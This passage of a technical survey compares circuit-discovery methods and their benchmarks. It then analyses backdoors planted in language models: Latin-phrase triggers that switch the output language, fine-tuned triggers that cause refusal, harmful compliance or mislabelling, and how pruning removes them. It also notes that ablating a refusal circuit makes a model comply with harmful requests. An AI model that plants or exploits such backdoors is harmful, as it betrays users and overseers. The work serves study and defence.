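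The table gives CMD scores from the shared task, and the last column gives the AUC on the model with a known circuit. All CMD tests used contrast inputs for ablation.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Colours, Qwen | Colours, Llama | Easy ARC, Llama | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| EAP, search with averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
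| EAP, search with contrast inputs | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended token vectors | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – | – | – |
| Filtered edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 | – | – |

The two EAP rows show how much CMD depends on searching and testing with the same kind of ablation. On IOI in GPT-2, a search that used averages had a CMD of 0.29, while one that used contrast inputs had a CMD of 0.03. Yet the search with averages recovered the known circuit slightly better, so a low CMD doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right edges.

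The last two rows are entries to the 2025 competition. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from three versions of EAP with those from Edge Pruning, which they initialized with EAP-IG's scores to speed it up. Nikankin and colleagues recomputed edge scores on many resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges that help the task, and chose the edges jointly by integer programming instead of taking those with the highest scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports especially strong CMD scores for Nikankin and colleagues and the strongest CPR scores for Mondorf and colleagues' hybrid ensemble. But only three teams entered the circuit track, and Nikankin and colleagues' edge filtering did poorly on the colour questions in Llama.

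No single method leads on every model and task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested relevance patching (RelP) on Llama-3.1, where it had the best CMD on three tasks and the second-best on the other two. The paper compared RelP with the results in the original benchmark paper, so it doesn't show whether RelP beats the competition entries.

Both summary scores have weaknesses. The hybrid ensemble's CPR for IOI in GPT-2 is 2.43, so on average its circuits favoured the right answer more than twice as strongly as the model did. Circuits with an average f of 2.43 must have a CMD of at least 1.43, so the ensemble's CMD of 0.03 must come from circuits with a different selection of edges.

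*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalises a method for correctly finding components that work against the behaviour. These components get large absolute scores, so they are added to the circuit early and lower its faithfulness. The objection is reasonable for small circuits, but a circuit that includes the opposing components without the helpful ones they offset does behave differently from the model.

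CMD also gives small circuits very little weight, which is a more practical problem. Circuits with up to 5% of the edges occupy only a twentieth of the range of k. If a method's circuits recovered nothing at 5% and everything from 10% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.07, which looks excellent beside the 0.75 for random scores. In GPT-2 Small, 5% is more than 1,600 edges, while ACDC's Greater-Than circuit had 68. For a user who wants a circuit small enough to read, faithfulness at that size matters more than the benchmark average.

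### Several circuits for one behaviour

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT and use it to compare six methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small. They measured faithfulness twice, once by replacing everything outside the circuit with its value on a contrast prompt and once by replacing it with zero. They also counted how many of 15 heads from the hand-traced circuit appeared among each method's 15 highest-scoring nodes.

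| Method | Faithfulness, contrast values | Faithfulness, zeros | Hand-traced heads found | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 63 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 |

EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that follows a curved path between the two inputs, and IBCircuit learns a mask. The choice of replacement value reverses some rankings. For example, EAP-GP beats CD-T with contrast values but loses badly to it with zeros. ACDC scored low partly because the set-up converted its edges into a fixed number of nodes. Seth and colleagues don't present the results as a general ranking, and most of their tests used a single random seed.

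They highlight CD-T, the contextual decomposition method, because its selection is faithful but its top nodes include none of the hand-traced heads. This is weaker evidence than it seems that one behaviour has two different circuits. Twelve of CD-T's top 15 nodes are MLP layers, which the hand-traced list leaves out, so at most three could have matched. The circuits Seth and colleagues scored were also probably much larger than 15 nodes. In their Llama and Qwen tests, the same setting kept about 70% of all nodes. If it did so in GPT-2 Small, any two circuits would share at least 60 of the model's 156 nodes.

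Some of the reported stability would also be expected by chance. Across six models and two tasks, circuits found on three resamples of the data had an average Jaccard index between 0.80 and 0.92, but two random selections of 70% of the nodes would have an index of about 0.54.

The argument that several circuits can explain one behaviour doesn't depend on this experiment, since two redundant heads already give two equally faithful circuits. Those two circuits would have no overlap, so the common reply of looking for what different circuits share, as Wu and Barez did for one IOI prompt, wouldn't help there. The union of the circuits is more useful than the overlap for removing a behaviour. A single circuit may be enough to explain one output, provided that nobody presents it as the only one.

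Seth and colleagues also found a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, consisting of 256 of 364 nodes. When they used contrast values outside the circuit, it recovered 85% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. When they used zeros instead, the score was −2.61, and the model leaned towards complying. A circuit can therefore seem to account faithfully for a safety behaviour in one test and produce the opposite behaviour in another.

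High faithfulness also doesn't predict how a model will behave after someone edits it. Seth and colleagues used ten methods of scoring components to choose which 30% of a Llama model to prune. The scoring methods that produced the most faithful circuits tended to preserve the least accuracy on yes-or-no questions, with a rank correlation of −0.78. They caution that they tested only one model and one task. Still, a defender who plans to remove a backdoor should test the edited model rather than infer the outcome from the circuit's faithfulness.

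### Circuits that change with the dataset

A circuit also depends on which examples the researcher happens to use. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, cite work by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), who found that EAP-IG's circuits changed markedly when they paraphrased the prompts. *Certified Circuits* offers a way to limit this instability. It works with any search method that selects components from a set of examples:

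1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p.
2. Run the search on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component enters the circuit.
4. Keep a component if it enters in more than a share τ of runs, such as 95%. Reject it if it stays out in more than that share, and otherwise leave it undecided. Undecided components don't enter the final circuit.

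The guarantee rests on a simple observation. If somebody replaces one example, the change can only affect runs in which that example survives the deletion. If somebody replaces r examples, all of them drop out with probability pʳ, and in those runs the search sees the same data as before. The share of runs that include a component can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that started above τ stays above one half as long as

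τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5, which gives r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the limit is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. Anani and colleagues used these values for images, with 50 images per class. For the Greater-Than task they used τ = 0.90 and p = 0.99, which covers 50 changes to a set of 100 prompts, but each search then uses only one prompt on average.

The shares come from a finite number of runs, so Anani and colleagues add a hypothesis test. A first batch of runs suggests whether a component belongs in the circuit. A fresh batch then tests the hypothesis that the true share is no higher than τ. Because they test thousands of components, they divide the permitted error of 0.001 by the number of components, so that all the decisions together hold with 99.9% confidence. The test checks whether the search selects a component reliably, but not whether the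 component contributes to the behaviour.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays unchanged within the limit r, but their proof supports the slightly weaker claim that a component's share stays above one half, not above τ. An accepted component therefore can't become a rejected one, but it can still drop out of the circuit. With the image setting, for example, replacing one image could lower a component's share from 95% to 55%. A majority vote would still include the component, but the procedure would leave it undecided and exclude it from the circuit.

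The guarantee also covers only changes to the examples, not changes to the ablation, metric or search method, and it doesn't establish that the circuit is complete. If the search consistently picks a wrong component, the procedure will certify it. Anani and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) that addresses a different risk by proving that a fixed circuit stays faithful under small changes to the input. So far that method works only for small models and datasets.

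In the experiments, certified circuits were usually smaller than uncertified ones. On IOI, EAP-IG needed 30% of GPT-2 Small's edges to reach its best accuracy of 100%, while the certified version needed 13%. On Greater-Than, the figures were 4% and 1%. In ResNet-101, a convolutional image classifier, certified circuits for individual classes reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the units, while circuits from the ordinary search reached 83% with 70%. The full network's accuracy was 78%.

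Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, which explains how a circuit can outperform the network it comes from. A damaged network that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. The image results therefore show that the circuits are sufficient to produce the class label, but not that they can tell the class from others. The same applies to a backdoor circuit tested only on triggered images.

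For the image classifiers, a thousand runs took only about 2.4 times as long as one, because the program stored each image's scores and just recombined them for each subset. ACDC can't reuse scores this way because each decision depends on earlier deletions, so certifying its circuits would require repeating the whole search. Anani and colleagues also tested the vision transformer ViT-B/16, using the 9,216 output channels of its MLP layers as units. Nobody has yet shown how the method performs on circuits of attention heads in a vision transformer.

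### What "minimal" can mean in practice

Papers often describe a circuit as the minimal subgraph that produces a behaviour. Finding the smallest one is a hard problem even when the effect of every component is known. Suppose a behaviour needs two signals. Head a supplies both, head b supplies only the first and head c only the second:

output = min( max(a, b), max(a, c) )

All three heads equal 1 on the behaviour input and 0 on the contrast input. If ACDC tests a first, it deletes a, because b and c together still supply both signals. It then has to keep b and c. If it tests b and c first, it deletes both and keeps a. Both circuits are perfectly faithful and neither can lose another head, but one has two heads and the other has one.

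Finding the smallest circuit means finding the fewest heads that together supply every signal. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of heads. Testing every subset of edges is infeasible, since GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges and therefore 2^32,491 subsets.

This is a worst-case statement. Trained networks may have more regular structure that makes good circuits easier to find, and learning a mask can work in some cases where deleting one edge at a time gets stuck. But in a model of realistic size, neither lets a researcher prove that no smaller circuit exists.

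In practice, "minimal" can only mean small under a stated metric, set of contrast inputs and search order. For others to check a claim that a backdoor depends on ten attention heads, the researcher has to report the metric, the contrast images, the values that replaced the other components, the allowed loss of faithfulness, and the order in which the search tested the heads. Repeating the search in a different order can show whether another set of ten heads would also work.

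## Do backdoors in language models have circuits of their own?

Two teams have reached nearly opposite answers. Lasnier and colleagues studied a backdoor that makes a language model switch from English to French, and found that it works partly through attention heads the model also uses for ordinary French. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, stopped a different backdoor by switching off 0.42% of a model's units, with little effect on its other abilities. They concluded that backdoors occupy specialised circuits separate from the rest of the model. The difference matters for removing backdoors, because cutting out heads that a backdoor shares with other abilities damages those abilities too.

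A backdoor has to detect the trigger and then produce the attacker's output. It could use its own components to detect the trigger and the model's existing components to produce the output, so it may have a circuit of its own for only one of the two steps.

### Heads shared with ordinary language

Lasnier and colleagues used Gaperon, a family of mainly English and French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

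The contrast inputs contain fake Latin triggers, so that heads that respond to any odd Latin phrase don't count as trigger heads. The researchers wrote ten fakes for each language to average out the quirks of any single phrase. Each word in a fake has the same number of tokens as the corresponding word in the real trigger.

They took 1,000 English passages, split each into an opening and a continuation, and had another model translate both parts. For French, they then ran two searches over all the heads:

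- To find trigger heads, they followed an English opening with either the real trigger or a fake one. They patched each head's average output on the real trigger into the runs with fake triggers.
- To find language heads, they used no triggers and compared French openings with English ones. They patched each head's average output on French openings into the runs with English openings.

In both searches, the effect of a head was the change in the log probability of the first token of the French continuation:

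effect = log p(token, head patched) − log p(token, head not patched)

They did the same for German and compared the ten strongest heads from each search. Depending on the model and language, the two searches shared three to six heads, giving a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by all distinct heads in the two sets) of 0.18 to 0.43. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they shared five heads for French and six for German. That model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of ten would share 0.1 heads on average, with an expected index below 0.01.

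The language heads don't seem to be a by-product of the backdoors. Openings in Italian and Spanish, for which Gaperon has no trigger, led to many of the same heads. The most strongly shared head also usually gave similar outputs for a language's trigger and for ordinary text in that language. The cosine similarity between a head's two average outputs, where 1 means the same direction, was at least 0.37 in the two larger models and for German in the smallest, but only 0.13 for French in the smallest.

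However, random heads are a weak baseline, because both searches measure the probability of the same French token, and some late heads may affect that token whatever causes the switch. A stricter baseline would be the overlap with heads that produce an unrelated change in the output, such as a switch from prose to code. Also, between four and seven of the top ten trigger heads were not among the top ten language heads. The overlap is good evidence that the trigger uses some of the model's language heads, but it doesn't rule out components that serve only the backdoor.

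The ablation results are weaker still for French. The researchers ablated the shared heads and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the continuation, compared with ablating the same number of random heads. The damage for German was substantial in all three models, both with the trigger and in ordinary German, but the damage for French was close to zero in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the large amount of French in the training data gave these models redundant routes to French. Such routes would resemble the backup heads in the indirect object identification circuit. Removing the shared heads would therefore probably not disable the French backdoor.

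To find where the model recognises the trigger, the researchers patched the residual stream one layer and one token at a time. The trigger's signal formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model, usually at the trigger's last token. In the largest model, it formed within the first four to seven layers. Most of the trigger heads in the 8-billion-parameter model are in its upper third, so components in earlier layers must recognise the trigger long before most of these heads act on it.

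### The French trigger from first layer to last

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French backdoor through the 8-billion-parameter model. The trigger has nine tokens, three for each word, and the model has 32 layers, numbered from 0. They describe three stages:

1. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the nine tokens into the last one.
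2. In layers 8 to 30, the signal stays in the residual stream at that position. No MLP layer there adds to it. The attention layer at 17 seems to contribute, but its effect varies widely between prompts.
3. In layer 31, the MLP layer turns the signal into higher scores for French words. Restoring this one layer's output recovered about 62% of the backdoor's effect.

In the first stage, no head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20 to 25%, so some backdoors have no single important head.

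The first stage depends on the particular words but hardly on their order. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible word orders, and 70% of the time when the words were fully reversed. Shuffling the nine tokens across words cut the share of prompts favouring French from 98% to 12%, and left all 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 with effects near zero. Kulumba and colleagues infer that these heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then combine the three words in any order.

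This stage is the part of the circuit most likely to be specific to the backdoor. But the same heads may also assemble ordinary words that span several tokens. Testing them on rare words that aren't triggers would show whether they respond specifically to the trigger phrase.

For the second stage, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that use the residual stream to distinguish French text from English. The probes identified ordinary French correctly at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English from layers 17 to 26 and returned to French only at the end. The signal was still present throughout, since corrupting the residual stream at the trigger's last token in any single layer almost eliminated the switch to French.

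Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal's direction is at right angles to the one for natural French. This is uncertain, as they partly concede, because the difference between French and English sentences has no consistent direction in layers 16 to 29, which leaves no stable axis for comparison. The probe results still show that the model can carry a signal that leads to French without resembling French text, which is a problem for defences that look for signs of the output language in the middle layers.

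The corruption test is also less informative in the first and last layers. In the last layer, the result is unavoidable because the model predicts the next word from this position alone. In the first layers, the position still holds the trigger's last token, so corrupting it spoils the trigger itself. In the layers between, the test shows that later heads don't rebuild the signal from the other eight tokens. But the test can't separate the backdoor from ordinary processing, since everything the model needs to predict the next word passes through the same position, and corrupting it sometimes produced nonsense.

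The way the trigger was corrupted affected the results most in the early layers. Kulumba and colleagues first replaced the trigger's token vectors with random noise, which led to garbled output in six of the ten cases they inspected. They then repeated the main tests with common English words in place of the trigger. Restoring the last token's residual stream at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with common words. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points. Estimates of how early a model recognises a trigger therefore depend on what replaces the trigger in the comparison.

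The comparison by Lasnier and colleagues ranked only attention heads, but the third stage shows that the component with the largest effect is an MLP layer. An earlier study of backdoors planted by fine-tuning, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), also named MLPs as the most important part of the mechanism. Kulumba and colleagues argue that the final MLP layer treats the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike. The 62% figure comes from triggered prompts, so it doesn't establish whether this is true. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and the backdoor might use different ones from ordinary French.

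### Features that detect the trigger and features that control it

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for a finer unit that would separate the backdoor from everything else at the same position. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ hⱼ · dⱼ

Here b is a constant vector, each direction dⱼ is called a feature, and hⱼ measures how strongly that feature is present. Most of the hⱼ are zero for any given input. The residual stream of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model has 4,096 dimensions, and one of the dictionaries for it had 32,768 features. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as French text or the presence of the trigger.

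Antoun and colleagues distinguish two properties of a feature:

- A feature detects the trigger if it is active at the end of triggered prompts and inactive on other text. They measured this by the F1 score, which is 1 when a feature catches every triggered prompt and raises no false alarms.
- A feature controls the behaviour if setting it to zero stops the switch on triggered prompts, or if adding it to prompts without a trigger causes a switch.

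At layer 15, the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream all contained features with an F1 score of 1, but only the residual-stream features gave substantial control. In the best French case, removing a set of them cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and adding a single one made 89% of trigger-free prompts continue in French. One attention feature detected the French trigger perfectly, but adding it produced French only 1% of the time, and removing it had no effect.

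A head can detect the trigger without controlling the backdoor behavior for at least two reasons. Later components may not use its signal, or the signal may be one of several redundant copies. The residual stream contains the sum of all earlier outputs, so removing a feature there is like removing it from many components at once. Residual stream interventions may therefore give better control as much because of their location as because of the kind of feature they remove. In either case, a search that lists every component responding to the trigger will overstate the size of the circuit.

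A feature can also reflect the outcome without causing it. After the last layer, the strongest French feature mainly promoted common French words. Removing the selected features there did not reduce the share of French continuations, which was 71% before and 77% after.

The German results are harder to explain. Removing residual-stream features at layer 15 reduced German continuations from 92% to zero in one run, but adding features almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the models saw too little German in training, less than 1% of the total. Another of their experiments suggests instead that the features chosen for detecting the trigger didn't include one that can make the model write German. When they trained autoencoders on text without any triggers, one residual-stream feature made the model continue 93% of trigger-free prompts in German, and another made it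 continue 91% in French.

Those autoencoders weren't trained on the trigger, so the two features probably represent ordinary language. That would fit the idea of shared output machinery. But the experiment can't show that the trigger uses these features, because just replacing the residual stream with the autoencoder's approximation stopped most of the French switches and all of the German ones.

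The researchers also tested whether the French and German triggers share features. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the same feature detected both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare. In the 1-billion-parameter model, this happened in none of the ten layers they could compare. The control texts were translation requests and samples of training data, with no fake Latin triggers, so the shared features might respond to any strange Latin phrase after an English text rather than specifically to planted triggers. Adding the fake triggers from Lasnier and colleagues as a control would test this.

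### A circuit found with paired masks

Yu and colleagues make the strongest claim for a separate circuit. They planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B by fine-tuning each model on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. The first backdoor makes the model refuse any request that begins with a nonsense phrase of three Latin-sounding words. The second makes it comply with harmful requests that contain "cf". The third makes it mislabel news items that have been rewritten as poetry.

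Their units are neurons, by which they mean the individual outputs of the weight matrices in both attention and MLP layers. Each neuron has two on-off switches, which they trained with the straight-through estimator on 100 examples. One set of switches selects a clean subgraph, and the other selects a backdoor circuit. Training pursues three goals:

- The clean subgraph should answer ordinary inputs as the full model does, and triggered inputs as if the trigger were absent.
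- The backdoor circuit should give the attacker's output on triggered inputs and depart from the model's normal answers on ordinary ones.
- The clean subgraph should be large, the backdoor circuit small, and the overlap between them small.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after removing every neuron outside the clean subgraph. The last column gives results on datasets not used to plant the backdoor or train the switches.

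| Model and backdoor | Neurons removed | ASR before | ASR after | ASR after, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42% | 100% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Llama, harmful compliance | 0.13% | 90.6% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama, wrong label | 0.14% | 100% | 15.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, harmful compliance | 0.13% | 85.6% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen, wrong label | 0.08% | 100% | 10.9% | 6.6% |

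For the Llama refusal backdoor, the model kept 99% of its average score on three general benchmarks. Its mathematics score fell from 72.5% to 72.0%, and its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell from 68.8% to 67.2%. On ordinary prompts from the fine-tuning dataset, its score for word overlap with the reference answers fell further, from 80.2 to 72.1.

Yu and colleagues' training objective favours separation from the start. Let a be 1 if a neuron is in the clean subgraph and b be 1 if it is in the backdoor circuit, and let both be 0 otherwise. With the published settings, the third goal adds this penalty for every neuron:

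a · b + 0.5 · (1 − a) + 5 · b

| The neuron is in | Penalty |
|---|---|
| the clean subgraph only | 0 |
| neither | 0.5 |
| the backdoor circuit only | 5.5 |
| both | 6 |

Once a neuron is in the backdoor circuit, removing it from the clean subgraph therefore improves the training objective by 0.5. If the backdoor circuit and the clean subgraph turned out to be separate, the penalty would be part of the reason.

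The published figures don't show such a separation, however. In Llama, the backdoor circuit for refusal contains 1.7% of the neurons and reaches an attack success rate of 100% when run alone. The neurons it shares with the clean subgraph also make up 1.70% of the model, so almost the whole circuit lies inside that subgraph. Yu and colleagues call the overlap minimal because it is a small share of the model, but it should be compared with the size of the circuit. A random circuit of the same size would overlap about as much, since the clean subgraph contains 99.58% of all neurons. The other backdoors follow the same pattern.

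This also means that the 0.42% of neurons removed from the model and the 1.7% in the backdoor circuit are largely different sets. Even allowing for rounding, at most 13% of the removed neurons can belong to the circuit. The 0.42% figure therefore describes neurons whose removal stops the backdoor, and gives little information about which neurons are enough to produce it.

The clean subgraph contains nearly all of the backdoor circuit, yet it doesn't show the backdoor behaviour. The circuit must therefore act differently alone than it does inside the model. This may be because the method sets switched-off neurons to zero, so the circuit runs with 98% of the model silent. Training a mask under such unusual conditions may create a behaviour that the model doesn't otherwise have. When Conmy and colleagues shuffled a model's attention weights, for example, a learned mask could still partly reproduce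 the original behaviour. A good control would be to train the same switches on Llama before planting the backdoor. If this also produced a circuit that refuses when the trigger appears, the 1.7% circuit would be better evidence of how flexible masks are than of how the backdoor works.

The removal result is more convincing, because a model that keeps 99.58% of its neurons still works almost normally. But behaviours that weren't planted can also depend on a small set of units. Yu and colleagues also searched for the units behind Llama's ordinary refusal of harmful requests. Removing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the MLP neurons raised the share of successful harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%. The score on MMLU, a test of general ability, fell by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the backdoor. This is some evidence that the planted refusal is easier to separate from the rest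 of the model than the ordinary one, although the two searches used different units and settings.

They also repeated the search for the refusal backdoor with attention heads instead of single neurons. Removing 37 of Llama's 1,024 heads (3.61%) left an ASR of 6.6% on the original dataset and 14.4% on a new one. Removing heads therefore suppresses most of this backdoor, but removing neurons suppresses it more completely and takes a smaller share of the units.

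### Removing one head at a time

Some researchers have scored the heads behind a backdoor individually. Yu and colleagues describe one such method from *Backdoor Attribution* (2025), an earlier paper with the same first author. It sets a head's output to zero and measures how far the probability of the attacker's output falls:

score = average over triggered inputs of [ p(attacker's output) − p(attacker's output, head set to zero) ]

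The method then combines the highest-scoring heads into a single vector. This vector is meant to strengthen the backdoor when added to the model's activations and weaken it when subtracted. Like any score based on removing single heads, this one is low for each of two redundant heads. It would also work poorly on a backdoor like Gaperon's, in which many heads each contribute a little.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, report much larger effects for single heads. They planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the trigger "Current year 2024", then disabled heads one at a time by making each attend equally to all the tokens it can read from. In layer 18, the most important layer for this backdoor, disabling one head lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by about 40% on average.

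Ablating any one head lowered the ASR by almost the same amount, between 39.8% and 43.2%. If one or two heads carried the backdoor, they would stand out. The effects also add up to far more than 100%, so they can't be separate contributions. Perhaps the backdoor needs all the heads in the layer to work together, or perhaps disturbing any head there upsets the layer's output enough to weaken the backdoor. Measuring the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs during each ablation would help distinguish these explanations.

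Lin and colleagues then planted two more backdoors in the same model as part of a defence. The critical layer for the original trigger moved from 18 to 4, and removing a single head there lowered the ASR by 94% on average. They interpret this as old and new backdoors converging on a shared pathway. However, the extra training had replaced the original trigger's response with that of the new backdoors, and their method is designed to make the new triggers' internal states more similar. The second measurement was therefore made on a retrained model and is weak evidence of how the original backdoor worked.

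A different approach is to compare a poisoned model with an unpoisoned one. Baker and Babu-Saheer did this with Qwen2.5-3B in 2025 and, according to Lasnier and colleagues, found that attention patterns differed in the later layers. Such a comparison mixes the trigger's mechanism with the other effects of poisoning, but running both models with and without the trigger would separate them:

(poisoned with trigger − poisoned without) − (unpoisoned with trigger − unpoisoned without)

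The first bracket measures how the poisoned model responds to the trigger, and the second subtracts how any model of this kind responds to the same odd phrase. If no unpoisoned copy is available, fake triggers serve much the same purpose.

### Why the answers differ

The studies of Gaperon and the work of Yu and colleagues differ in almost every respect, so their disagreement can't be attributed to any one cause. The trigger is an unlikely explanation, since both used phrases of three Latin-sounding words.

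| | Gaperon studies | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When the backdoor was planted | pretraining | fine-tuning |
| What it does | switches the output language | refuses, complies or mislabels |
| Units | heads, MLP layers, autoencoder features | mainly neurons |
| Method | patching and feature interventions | paired masks with an overlap penalty |
| Ordinary behaviour used for comparison | writing in the same language | almost everything the model does |

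Whether a backdoor has its own circuit probably depends on the behaviour it triggers. Continuing a text in French requires the model's existing ability to write French, so a backdoor that triggers this almost inevitably shares some circuitry at the output. A fixed refusal requires much less, but Llama could already refuse before anyone planted the backdoor, so its refusal backdoor could have used that ability.

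The effect of timing is harder to predict. A model trained on the trigger during pretraining learns it alongside everything else, which creates many opportunities to share components. But fine-tuning on 1,000 examples can do little to build new mechanisms and may mostly redirect existing ones. Both arguments are plausible, but none of these experiments tests them.

Comparing circuits by larger units, such as whole attention heads, makes overlap more likely. If a head writes one direction for ordinary French and another for the trigger, a comparison of heads counts it as shared even though a comparison of directions would find no overlap. In the larger Gaperon models, the most strongly shared head has highly similar outputs in the two cases, which is evidence against this explanation of the overlap for that head, but not for the others.

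The choice of comparison may matter most. Lasnier and colleagues compared the trigger heads with those for one closely related behaviour. Yu and colleagues compared their backdoor circuit with a subgraph containing more than 99% of the model, so even a random circuit would overlap with it almost completely. A closer comparison would be between the circuit for the planted refusal and the one for Llama's ordinary refusals, using the same units for both.

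The evidence best supports a mixed answer. Gaperon's French backdoor seems to recognise its trigger in the early layers and then use some of the model's existing language heads. The heads that recognise the trigger may be specific to the backdoor, although nobody has shown that they do nothing else. For the backdoors planted by fine-tuning, a small set of neurons is necessary, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that the whole mechanism is separate.

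A useful first experiment would exchange the methods. Researchers could train paired masks on Gaperon's French backdoor, once with the overlap penalty and once without, and patch heads in the Llama refusal model using fake triggers as contrast inputs. This requires no new pretraining. A larger experiment would use one architecture and plant both a French and a refusal backdoor, each with the same kind of trigger. One copy of the model would receive them during pretraining and another during fine-tuning. The researchers would then search for all four backdoor circuits, and for ordinary French and ordinary refusal, with both methods and both unit sizes. Each possible cause predicts a different result:

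| If the cause is | the experiment should show |
|---|---|
| the method | the same backdoor looks shared with patching and separate with paired masks |
| the unit size | the overlap falls when the units change from heads to neurons |
| the time of planting | the same backdoor overlaps differently in the two copies |
| the behaviour | the French and refusal backdoors overlap differently within one copy |

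Counting shared units wouldn't be enough, because a circuit may contain units that contribute little. The researchers would also have to remove the shared and unshared parts separately, measuring both the ASR and the related ordinary behaviour each time. If removing only the unshared part stopped the French backdoor and left ordinary French intact, the backdoor would have an essential part of its own, however many heads it shared.

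## Can circuits of heads and MLPs be found in vision transformers?

Researchers first developed edge-by-edge searches such as ACDC for language models. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) adapt ACDC to images. They describe their method, Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), as the first search over the connections of a vision transformer. It finds small circuits for recognising ordinary classes and for typographic attacks, in which a word written on a picture changes the model's answer. Typographic attacks are the closest case they tested to a planted backdoor, which they did not test.

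### Earlier visual circuits

The first circuits in vision models were made of neurons or channels in convolutional networks. Olah and colleagues found by hand that a car-detecting neuron in the classifier InceptionV1 draws mainly on three neurons in the layer before, which respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, automated this kind of search using functional connectivity, which is how strongly one neuron's activation affects another's on a given set of images. They multiplied the size of a neuron's activation by the gradient of a neuron in the next layer, averaged over the images, and kept the k neurons per layer with the strongest links. They repeated the selection until the set stopped changing. With 100 pictures of cars and k = 5, the method recovered all four neurons of the hand-traced circuit and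 several others that respond to cars. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, linked concepts, rather than neurons, across layers. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) argues that such concepts don't correspond to the network's structure, which makes it hard to tell where a concept arises.

### What connections add to a list of units

A list of important units doesn't show how information moves between them. For example, in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ablated each of the 144 heads in a Chinese version of CLIP, one at a time. Removing the most harmful head raised the model's score for finding the right image from 79.9 to 81.1. This shows that the head lowers the score, but not which later components it affects.

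Cutting a connection is also more selective than ablating a whole component. Suppose a head writes both an object's colour and a trigger signal into the residual stream, and only MLP 9 uses the trigger signal. Ablating the head would also remove the colour information for every later component. Cutting only the edge from the head to MLP 9 stops the trigger signal from reaching MLP 9 and leaves the colour information available to all other later components.

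### Making a contrast image

Images have no obvious equivalent of swapping one name for another in a prompt. A zebra covers many patches of continuous pixel values, and no single token stands for "zebra". Covering the animal with a black box would remove it but also give the model a picture unlike those it was trained on.

Żukowska and colleagues use images from ForAug, a dataset built from ImageNet photographs. An automatic pipeline outlines the object (segmentation), then replaces it with plausible background (inpainting). For a photograph of a zebra, the behaviour input is the original and the contrast input is the same scene without the zebra. For each class, they use 128 photographs that the model classified correctly.

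The background is nearly the same in both pictures, so an edge that carries only background information has almost the same value in both runs, and Vi-CD deletes it. Żukowska and colleagues count this as an advantage because the circuit then reflects the object and not the background. But background information still reaches the output through edges outside the circuit. If a model recognises a fish partly by the angler holding it, the circuit will not show this.

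### Why the heads in a layer share one input

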